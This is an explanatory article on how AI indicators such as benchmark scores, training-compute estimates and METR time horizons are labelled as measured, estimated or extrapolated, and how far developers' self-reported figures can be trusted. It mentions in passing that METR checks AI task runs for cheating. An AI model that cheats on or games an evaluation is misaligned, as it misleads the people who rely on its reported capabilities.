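# Measured, extrapolated and estimated: how AI indicators are labelled, and how far to trust laboratories' own figures

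## Two questions to ask of any figure about AI

AI indicators are numbers that companies, governments and research groups publish repeatedly to show the state or pace of artificial intelligence. Scores on standard tests are the most familiar. Others track the computing power used to train a model, the revenue of the company selling it, or the length of the tasks it can finish. These numbers often appear on one chart, although people use very different methods to produce them.

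The following three figures about AI could appear on the same chart. GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, scored 96.0% on a graduate-level science test, according to the company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. In 2027, an AI system will succeed half the time at a task that takes a skilled person 160 hours.

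The 96.0% was measured by marking answers. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders infer it from indirect evidence about the hardware and the length of the training run. The 160 hours for 2027 is an illustration based on round numbers, not on observations from that year. If task length starts at 20 hours and doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and reaches 160 hours. If it doubles every six months, it reaches 80 hours.

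### Data class and provenance

The label for how someone obtained a figure is its data class. A measured figure comes from recorded observations of the thing named, by a stated procedure, as with the science score. An estimated figure is an inference from indirect evidence about a past or present quantity for which nobody has published a direct observation, as with GPT-4's compute. An extrapolated figure continues a fitted trend beyond the observations, as with the task length for 2027. (Several organisations have labelling schemes of their own, and none is standard.)

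Estimates and extrapolations both rely on assumptions, but an extrapolation about the future can't yet be checked against records. GPT-4's training run has already happened, so OpenAI could settle estimates about it by publishing its records, whereas no disclosure could settle an extrapolated task length for 2027.

A separate question is the figure's provenance, meaning who produced it, with what access and what stake in the result. The 96.0% is self-reported, since OpenAI built the model and published the score. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the same model on the same science test, and its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports 96.3% at one reasoning setting and 96.1% at another. All three scores belong to the same data class, although only the first comes from the model's developer.

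The two questions are separate, though people often take "independent" to mean "reliable" and "self-reported" to mean "guesswork". Among the figures above, OpenAI's own science score is within 0.3 points of an outsider's, while the outsiders' figure for GPT-4's compute could be wrong by a wide margin and no one outside OpenAI could prove it.

Developers publish estimates too. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with roughly 75 for its predecessor. It inferred these times from what it calls latency simulations. Among independent sources, the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* sets out nine five-level scales that compare AI with human abilities. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, would prefer to base every rating on a formal test, but experts judge where no test exists, as in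 much of social interaction and creativity. It finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they describe systems well behind GPT-6 Astra.

| Data class | Self-report | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra at 96.0% on the science test | Artificial Analysis: the same model at 96.3% |
| Estimated | OpenAI: about 40 simulated minutes per computer task | OECD: expert ratings where no formal test exists |
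| Extrapolated | A developer's revenue projection for next year, from its growth so far | An outside group's task length for 2027 |

### What goes into a test score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. The science test above, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Even a multiple-choice score partly reflects how well a model follows instructions. Blind guessing would earn 25%, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, got an average of 15% from one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, over 16 runs. The model kept failing to put its answers in the required format, and Epoch gives no points for those answers.

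A harness (or scaffold) is the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In a footnote, OpenAI says it used its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". The same row of the table gives 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but the footnote covers only GPT-6 Astra. Readers cannot tell from that row how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the harness.

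Elicitation is the effort and choice of settings used to get a model's best performance. OpenAI's table lists each model's maximum score at any level of reasoning effort. This is defensible if the aim is to learn what a model can do, but when two settings differ only by luck, taking the maximum selects the luckier one.

Too little elicitation understates a model's ability, while tuning the prompts on the questions used for the score overstates it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, therefore suggests splitting the questions. A handful are used for exploration, 70–80% are used for tuning, and 20–30% are kept aside until the final run. These percentages are only a starting point, and on GPQA Diamond they would leave just 40 to 59 questions for the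 reported score.

Fewer questions make a score noisier. The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if the testers had drawn a different sample of similar questions. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* independent questions, the simple formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.96, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for 198 questions and 2.8 for 50.

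A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, here from roughly 93.3% to 98.7%. The formula is less accurate for scores this close to 100%, but the interval's width is about right. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should report standard errors or intervals of this kind, but OpenAI's table includes neither.

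One GPQA Diamond question is worth half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between OpenAI's score and the highest one from Artificial Analysis is less than one question. Strictly speaking, the interval just calculated is too wide for comparing those two scores, because both testers used the same questions, so any luck in the selection of questions affected both scores. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs, which testers can see only by repeating the test.

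Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. The error bars on its charts show one standard error either side of the mean, about a 68% interval, so a reader who takes them for 95% intervals will think the results are twice as precise as they are. Anthropic had reported 65% for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch got 55% ± 3. Doubling the margin gives 49% to 61%, which still excludes Anthropic's figure. Epoch attributes the discrepancy to different test settings, which the interval doesn't account for because it covers only chance variation. Epoch adds that testers often do not report their prompts. Gaps this large seem unusual, since in a later comparison Epoch found most developers' GPQA scores close to its own.

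### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places testers on a spectrum of independence. A developer testing its own model is a first party, a contractor is a second party and an independent outsider is a third party.

Not everyone uses the words this way. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a second-party audit as one by a contractual counterparty, such as a government agency buying the product, or by someone the counterparty hires. It also notes that some people would call a consultant paid by the audited company a "third party", even though the payment may rule the consultant out as external oversight. "Third-party testing" on a launch page may therefore mean testing by a firm under contract to the developer. Longpre's version is more useful for AI figures because it separates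 that firm from a tester with no such contract.

Independence depends on more than who pays. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure supplier. It adds two practical conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can keep doing so over time. Kenya's AI Safety Institute shows how far taking part in an evaluation can fall short of this. In a 2025 joint exercise, its researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

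AI companies largely control what outside testing covers, who does it, who pays for it and what becomes public, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges, and disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026 and credits it to METR, a nonprofit evaluator. An embedded evaluator can examine internal systems that outsiders cannot reach through a public interface, but only at the developer's invitation.

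*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access again, so an outside test result may apply to a version that customers no longer use.

Laboratories also test their rivals' models. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, its own medical benchmark, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% and GPT-6 Astra 63.4%. OpenAI's footnote describes the Claude tests as independent. OpenAI did not build Claude, but it did build the benchmark, the grader and the competing product. Because of cases like this, checking a figure's provenance includes checking whether its source has a stake in the result.

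### Who produces the figures

- Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test scores when they release a model, and for much of what happens inside the company they are the only source.
- Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, collects other results from leaderboards and primary sources, and keeps the two sets in separate tables with a source for each data point.
- METR measures time horizons, the length of task in skilled-human working time that a model completes at a given success rate.
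- The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, and tests new models on them.
- Artificial Analysis runs a common set of tests across many companies' models, records cost and speed alongside accuracy, and combines ten of the tests into an index.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and tests models as well as drafting guidance such as the document in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
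- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier systems, work that UK AISI describes as providing a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.
- Forecasting groups such as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute collect dates and probabilities from experts and practised forecasters, so their figures record judgements about the future.

### How an estimate turns into a fact

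Labels matter most once other people use a figure in their own calculations. Suppose an analyst in 2023 knows the training compute of a 2020 model, because its developer disclosed it, and estimates that GPT-4 used 64 times as much. A factor of 64 is six doublings, so compute doubled every six months over those three years. The analyst extends this trend for three more years and forecasts that the largest model of 2026 will use 64 × 64 = 4,096 times the compute of the 2020 model.

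If the estimate for GPT-4 was double the true value, the true growth factor is 32, and the same arithmetic gives 32 × 32 = 1,024. The original forecast would then be four times too high, and the error would grow with every further year of extrapolation.

Three years later, someone preparing a briefing finds the forecast and writes that the largest AI models use 4,000 times as much compute as in 2020. Nobody has measured this, but because the sentence is in the present tense and gives no range, a reader could easily think a laboratory had reported it. If the sentence included the words "extrapolated from an outside estimate for GPT-4", the reader could at least check the estimate.

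## Labelling schemes and a procedure for applying them

Statistical agencies had to label mixed data long before anyone published benchmark scores. One table of national incomes may contain a figure from a country's completed accounts, an early estimate for its neighbour and a forecast for next year. The codes agencies use to distinguish these figures, and the problems with those codes, are a good starting point for labelling AI figures.

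### Codes in official statistics

Many agencies exchange data in a format called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata Exchange). Seven international bodies sponsor it, including the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A value in an SDMX file can have a letter for its "observation status". Of the letters in SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), six matter most here:

- A (normal) is the default. Users can usually assume that the agency is confident in the value and doesn't expect to revise it dramatically.
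- E (estimated) means that the agency supplying the value used an estimation method or worked from limited data.
- I (imputed) means that the agency receiving the data filled a gap itself.
- F (forecast) marks a value for a future date.
- P (provisional) means that the agency used its standard method but will almost certainly revise the result.
- B (break) means that the content or method has changed since the previous period, so the two values may not be comparable.

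E covers quantities that already exist and F covers future ones, a distinction close to the one between estimated and extrapolated figures. E and I differ in who made the estimate. If OpenAI estimated a model's training compute and sent the number to a database, the code would be E, but if the database's staff estimated it, the code would be I. The list therefore mixes how a figure was produced with who produced it. SDMX acknowledges that the codes "represent different concepts" and attributes this to practical and historical reasons.

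Several codes can also apply to one value. SDMX gives the example of an estimate that coincides with a break in methodology. A database that stores only one code per value would lose one of those facts.

The default code, A, is a bigger problem. Where the status field is optional, users can read a missing code as A, so an unlabelled value looks the same as one the agency is confident in. (The November 2025 version of the list added a code for "unknown".) Even a deliberate A only records the supplier's confidence in its own number. OpenAI could give its 96.0% science score an A whether or not anyone else had repeated the test. The letters also don't show the size of the error, so a value marked E could be wrong by 2% or by a factor of ten.

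The United Nations keeps a database for the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030 on poverty, health and other matters. *Guidelines for the Global Data Structure Definition for Sustainable Development Goals Indicators* (2021) defines separate fields for who is supplying a value ("reporting type") and how the value was produced ("nature"). If an international agency passes on a country's own number, the reporting type is still "global", and only the nature field can show that the number came from the country. Suppliers can also add an upper and a lower bound, but both bounds and the nature field are optional.

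The categories of nature include country data, country-adjusted data, estimates and modelled data. Development Initiatives' *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken?* (2023) found that country data was the main source for only 44% of 194 indicators in the 2019 data. It also compared Malaysia's own health statistics with the UN's. Malaysia reported 80.9 cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 people in 2019 and 72.6 in 2020, a fall of about 10%. The UN database gave 92 for both years, labelled as an estimate. The label shows that 92 isn't Malaysia's own figure, but it doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth or why the estimate didn't fall.

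The IMF's World Economic Outlook, a twice-yearly set of economic data and forecasts, uses a simpler marker. Shaded cells in its tables are staff estimates and unshaded cells are actual data, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* (2025) guidance. The downloadable file has a column that gives the latest year of actual data, or zero if the whole series is estimated. The column used to be headed "Estimates Start After", which the IMF's *WEO Database Transition Guideline* (2026) matches to the field "LATEST_ACTUAL_ANNUAL_DATA" in the October 2025 database.

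A single cutoff year for each series is easy to publish and hard to misread, but it gives very different numbers the same label. If a country's latest actual figure is for 2023, a database from 2025 marks its estimate for 2024 and its forecast for 2030 in the same way, although the country's statisticians could soon replace the 2024 estimate with an actual figure. Each country team at the IMF also chooses its own forecasting method, so two shaded cells may come from quite different methods. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that the IMF can still revise "actual" values too.

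### Labels for AI data

Epoch AI's database of AI models has a confidence field with three levels: Confident, Likely and Speculative. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page defines them by size of error, with 90% intervals of roughly a factor of 3, 10 and 31 respectively in either direction. None of the official codes above is defined by size of error, which may be the most useful thing to know about an outsider's guess at training compute.

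The field gives one label to a model's training compute, size and amount of training data, based on the most uncertain of the three. A model with well-documented compute but a guessed amount of data would be labelled Speculative, which doesn't help a reader who only wants the compute.

The other limit is that the field doesn't separate self-reports from independent figures. If a developer reports all three values, Epoch AI rates them Confident, on the grounds that there is "little room for error". A number that outsiders calculated from fully reported hardware details gets the same rating. Rating self-reports this way is reasonable if the developer is accurate and honest, but the rating doesn't help a reader judge the developer's accuracy or honesty.

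A separate field records how each model's compute was estimated. Analysts need it because Epoch AI infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores. Anyone studying how compute affects benchmark scores has to exclude those models, since otherwise part of the relationship would come from the estimation method. Analysts can't identify these models from the confidence field alone, because other methods can produce equally uncertain estimates.

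*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has its strength in provenance. It covers about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models, from 30 organisations. Each result has a label showing whether the tester's relationship to the developer is first-party, third-party or collaborative. The labels are self-reported, so a contractor that describes itself as a third party could appear as one.

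The project has a formal test for scores that only the developer has reported. Let *m* be a model, *b* a benchmark and *μ* the exact metric, such as accuracy on one part of the benchmark. *R*(*m*, *b*, *μ*) is the set of all records of that score, and *ρ*(*r*) is the party label of record *r*. Then:

FPO(*m*, *b*, *μ*) = 1 if *ρ*(*r*) = first-party for every *r* in *R*(*m*, *b*, *μ*), and 0 otherwise.

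FPO stands for "first-party only". A single third-party record changes it from 1 to 0. A single collaborative record does too, so a 0 doesn't guarantee that anyone independent has run the test.

A second indicator, MP for "multi-party", equals 1 if *R*(*m*, *b*, *μ*) contains more than one record, so it counts records instead of parties. If OpenAI published the same score in two places and both entered the database, FPO would be 1 because every record came from the developer, and MP would also be 1 because there were two records. Anyone who took MP as a sign of independent confirmation would be wrong about that score.

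Reuel and colleagues also flag scores that disagree. They divide the gap between the highest and lowest scores from different parties by the full range of the scale, and flag any result above 0.05. Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI's 55% give 0.10. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same science test, 96.0% and 96.3%, give 0.003.

This threshold is the same for every metric and does not account for chance variation. If a model's true success rate is 60% and two testers each draw their own 50 questions, their scores will probably differ by more than 5 points. The formula also compares party labels, not organisations. Two outside testers have the same label, so a disagreement between them would not raise the cross-party flag.

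Even so, readers can rarely compare scores from different parties. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Among the remaining 1.8%, 7.2% exceeded the threshold, but among 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation, 51.9% did. The 7.2% and 51.9% figures count different units, and some of the difference may also come from repeated records by one organisation, which would usually agree with each other. Reuel and colleagues found that scores from developers alone were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), where models carry out tasks in several steps, and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

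They also check whether each record includes the settings needed to repeat the test. At minimum, a record needs the settings for the randomness of the model's output and the limit on its length, but 96.5% of results lacked at least one. On 180 pairs with both developer and outside scores, developers' records contained none of these settings, while outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. A "third-party" label therefore doesn't mean that someone else could repeat the test.

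| Scheme | Method | Source | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDMX status codes | Partly: normal, estimated, forecast, provisional | Only whether the sender or the receiver made an estimate | No |
| United Nations fields | Yes, in the optional nature field | Yes, in the reporting type | Optional upper and lower bounds |
| IMF marker | Only where actual data end | No | No |
| Epoch AI confidence field | No | No | Yes, in three bands |
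| Epoch AI estimation-method field | Yes, for training compute | No | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | Test settings, with a flag for missing ones | Yes, in three party labels | No, only a flag for gaps above 5% of the scale |

The UN's fields come closest to covering all three columns, if suppliers fill in the optional ones. Among the AI schemes, Epoch AI's confidence field and Evaluation Cards' party labels each cover what the other omits, and a publisher could use both.

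### Four questions for labelling a figure

Adding fields can make data harder to use. The default download of the IMF's new database has 68 fields, up from 10, and the IMF concedes that some users found this confusing. For an AI figure, the answers to four questions determine its data class and provenance.

1. Did anyone observe the quantity that the figure names? The name has to be exact for this to work. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced questions of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis. The score for those questions is measured. A score of 0.994 for the whole MATH family of tests would be an inference.
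2. Does the value lie inside the range of the data? A value on a trend line past the last observation is extrapolated. It remains so after its date has passed, until someone replaces it with an observation. A value read off the line between two observations is estimated.
3. Which inputs did someone assume? Write down each one with a plausible range. If the assumptions could change the figure enough to matter, it is estimated.
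4. Who ran the test or made the calculation, and what stake do they have in the result? The answer goes in a separate field and never changes the data class.

The last question needs its own field to avoid the problem with SDMX's E and I. When one code covers both method and source, users can't search for all estimates, or for everything a developer reported, without knowing which codes to combine.

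### The weakest-input rule

Many AI figures are calculated from other figures. A derived figure should take the weakest class among the inputs that significantly affect it. Measured is the strongest class, estimated is next and extrapolated is the weakest. This order reflects how easily someone could check a figure, not how accurate it is. A steady trend extrapolated by one month may be closer to the truth than an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

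Epoch AI's calculation for ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model for generating images, shows why the weakest input should decide. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on a type of Nvidia chip called the V100. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

2,500 chip-days × 125 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

The 0.3 is utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. OpenAI didn't report it, so Epoch AI assumed it, along with the number format that determines the top speed. With a utilisation of 0.5, the total would be 1.35 × 10²². Better records of the chip-days wouldn't remove this uncertainty, so the total is an estimate, even though its first input came from the developer.

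A composite index is a harder case. Suppose an index gives ten tests equal weight, and a new model has measured scores on nine of them. Nobody has run the tenth, so the publisher estimates a score of 60, with a plausible range from 40 to 80. The estimate could be wrong by 20 points, but it is only a tenth of the index, so the index could be wrong by at most 2 points. (The choice of equal weights doesn't affect the data class. Different weights would define a different index, so the choice isn't an assumption about the model.)

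Whether 2 points matter depends on the comparison. The missing test can't change the order if the next model is 15 points behind, but the estimate could affect which model comes first if the gap is 1 point. A publisher who ranks models by single points should therefore label this index value as estimated, but one who only sorts models into broad tiers could call it measured and mention the missing test in a note.

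Critics could object that the rule makes nearly every figure an estimate. Even a score on a multiple-choice test assumes that the answer key is correct. A measurement of how long a task takes skilled people assumes that the people in the sample were typical. If every figure has some assumed input and the weakest input always determines the label, readers would learn as little from "estimated" as they do from SDMX's default A.

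A labelling scheme can use a materiality threshold, so that an assumption counts only if it could change the figure by more than a stated amount. Epoch AI's confidence levels already work this way. Utilisation for language models is typically between 0.3 and 0.5, so an assumption within that range leaves an estimate in the Confident band. MedBERT was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers didn't report the arithmetic precision, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four and so moves it to Likely.

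A threshold answers the objection for test scores, but publishers have to choose it carefully. Allowing a threefold error makes sense for training compute, where models differ by factors of thousands, but not for a test scored out of 100. The best threshold is the smallest difference that the publisher invites readers to notice. The publisher should state it before calculating the figure, so that a laboratory cannot choose a threshold that keeps its own number in the measured class.

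Small errors in assumptions can also compound. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies a compute estimate by about 1.7. Three errors of that size in the same direction would multiply it by about 4.6, which is outside the Confident band, even though each one alone is well inside it. Independent errors will rarely all be in the same direction, but a publisher who tests the assumptions only one at a time would miss the possibility.

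When nobody can give a plausible range for an assumption, a threshold doesn't help. "Estimated" is still the right label, and the lack of a range is worth reporting too.

### The procedure on actual figures

The table below applies the four questions to figures from different sources. The 160-hour figure is the illustration used earlier, and the last row stands for any forecast of its type.

| Figure | Data class | Provenance | What decides the class |
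|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: 96.0% on GPQA Diamond | Measured | Self-report | OpenAI marked the model's answers |
| GPT-4: roughly 2 × 10²⁵ training operations | Estimated | Outside analysts | OpenAI published no count, and outsiders assumed the main inputs |
| GPT-6 Astra: roughly 40 minutes per computer task | Estimated | Self-report | The time comes from simulations of latency |
| Claude Fable 5.1's best possible score on HealthBench Professional: at least 58.1% | Measured, as a lower bound | OpenAI, a competitor that built the test | One set of test conditions gave 58.1%, and better ones might give more |
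| OECD rating of AI's social interaction | Estimated | Independent | Experts judged it because no formal test existed |
| Share of model and benchmark pairs with scores from one party: 98.2% | Measured for the database, estimated for all published scores | Independent | Reuel and colleagues counted the records they had collected |
| Task length in 2027: 160 hours | Extrapolated | Illustration | The date is past the last observation |
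| A forecasting panel's median year for an AI milestone | Extrapolated, by expert judgement | Independent, if no panel member has a stake | The event hasn't happened |

The label of the fourth row depends on wording. The 58.1% is a measured score when it describes the result of one test, but only a lower bound, itself subject to chance, when it describes the best that Claude Fable 5.1 can do. Similarly, when a model succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks in a time-horizon test, the evaluator can publish only that its time horizon is "at least" so many hours. Omitting "at least" would present a limit of the test as a fact about the model.

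The 98.2% is a measured figure for Reuel and colleagues' own database, but it becomes an estimate when a reader applies it to all published AI scores. The database may not be a fair sample of those scores because it contains a disproportionate number of English-language tests and of the most advanced models.

The expert forecast fits the scheme least well. "Extrapolated" is the nearest of the three classes, because the value lies beyond all observations and can't be an estimate of something that already exists. But the experts may not have fitted a trend to any data, so the label also needs the words "by expert judgement", or readers will look for a trend line. SDMX's F would cover the forecast, because that code applies to any value for a future date, however the forecaster arrived at it.

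## Measured figures: what a test result does and does not establish

"Measured" is the strongest of the three data classes, but a measured figure records only the result of a particular procedure. Another tester can follow a slightly different procedure with the same model and get a different number, and both figures would count as measured. To judge how much a score establishes, a reader needs to know which parts of the procedure could have changed it, and by how much.

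### A benchmark run, step by step

Few AI tests are simpler than GPQA Diamond, in which the tester only has to send the model an instruction, a question and four possible answers. Errors can still enter at every step, so Epoch AI uses it as the main example in a guide to why scores are hard to compare.

A test score depends partly on luck in which questions were chosen, and a laboratory may not run all of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that programmers have already fixed in open-source software. OpenAI ran only 477 of them when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

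The tester then needs a prompt. Epoch AI compared four programs for running GPQA Diamond, and no two had the same wording and settings. Their default temperatures, which control the randomness of a model's answers, were 0, 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI also tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Runs with identical settings varied by about as much, so the prompts may have made no difference.

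The harness has little effect on scores in a multiple-choice test but a large effect when the model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Two models 10 points apart could therefore swap ranks if their testers used different harnesses. Using one standard harness for every model avoids this, but may understate what a model can do in the product customers use.

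Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Many companies host the same open models, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host affected the scores of every open model it tried on GPQA Diamond. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and some cut answers short. In one case, the host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high. A tester who didn't notice would have published measured scores for three settings after testing only one.

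The size of these errors depends on how the tester handles failed requests. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. Artificial Analysis allows up to 30 attempts, reviews whatever still fails, and withholds results where persistent failures have caused problems. Hosts also served the newer model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so outside testers' scores from the first days after a release may be too low.

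Finally, a score depends on how the answers are marked. On GPQA Diamond, a short program looks for the letter the model chose, so badly formatted answers score zero. Coding tests run the model's code against a set of checks. For open-ended answers, many testers use a second AI model as the grader, and the choice of grader can noticeably change the score. On one of its tests, Artificial Analysis uses models from three companies as graders to reduce bias towards any one model family.

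### How much of a score is luck

The standard error, SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), was about 1.4 points for a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. For a score of 85%, it is

√(0.85 × 0.15/198) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points.

The 95% interval then runs from about 80% to 90%. The test would need 5,100 questions to bring the standard error down to half a point. Tests of longer tasks tend to have fewer tasks, because each one is expensive to write and run. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests in Artificial Analysis's index, has 66, so the score of a model that solves half of them in a single run has a standard error of 6.2 points.

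Repeating the test removes only part of this error. Suppose a model always gets a third of the questions right, always gets another third wrong and has an even chance on the rest. One run of 198 questions would have a standard error of 3.6 points. More runs could not reduce it below 2.9 points, because every run uses the same questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions is a different calculation. Suppose one gets 168 of the 198 right and the other gets 160, a gap of 4 points. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the better model got right, and *c* the number that only the other one did. The standard error of the gap is about

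√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the gap is probably real. If *b* is 24 and *c* is 16, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the gap could easily be luck. Both cases give the same two overall scores, so readers can't tell them apart unless the tester publishes results for each question, as Epoch AI does for its own runs of GPQA Diamond.

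These calculations account only for random error. If every request goes through a host that cuts answers short, adding questions will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the error from the shortened answers.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness had an even larger effect in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In each of its game-like environments, the model must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

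The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game. The model selects what to keep in its visible notes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

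| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. The 99.9% is the highest of six results that average 98.3%, and ARC Prize gives no uncertainty intervals, so some of the 1.6-point difference from the average may be luck. ARC Prize also does not explain why low effort scored worse than none in the Standard harness.

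Both figures are measured, because each time ARC Prize ran the model itself, recorded what it did and scored it by a published method. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, because those models took the test under the same conditions. The 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer can get from GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's features. Since neither is the only ARC-AGI-3 score, readers can't tell which one they have if a publisher omits the name of the harness.

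TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own launch report, set the 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from a different one, so the comparison showed a gap of 92.1 points. On equal terms the gap is 54.9 points, which is still very large.

The 30.2% result for Claude Opus 5 in OpenAI's launch table also depended heavily on the harness. According to TNW, the same model later cleared every level using a harness from the chip company Nvidia.

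### How METR turns successes into hours

METR's time horizon takes more calculation than a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as a way to express AI ability in human terms, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (For times of 2 and 8 hours, this is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.) It then starts six runs of the AI on each task and checks them for cheating. The last step is to fit a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, a method that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The curve has the form

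*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for a task and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With *h* at 2 hours and *β* at 1, the model would have an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 8-hour ones.

A 2-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system takes to do them. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies across 2-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

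Estimates enter through the human times. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

Under the weakest-input rule, this changes the data class of the longest horizons. A 12-hour horizon is an estimate, even though METR recorded all the AI's attempts, because most of the human times near the crossing point are estimates. If those estimates were all 50% too high, the true horizon could be up to a third shorter. A 20-minute horizon can still be a measured figure if METR timed people on most of the tasks near that length.

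METR thinks its measured human times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because its testers lack the background knowledge that employees have. Using only successful attempts could shorten them, since the people who would have taken longest may have given up. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the sample of testers is far too small and biased, and that the tasks are too unrealistic for the results to mean much. The lack of realism is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work, and METR itself warns against that reading. It matters less when comparing two models on the same tasks.

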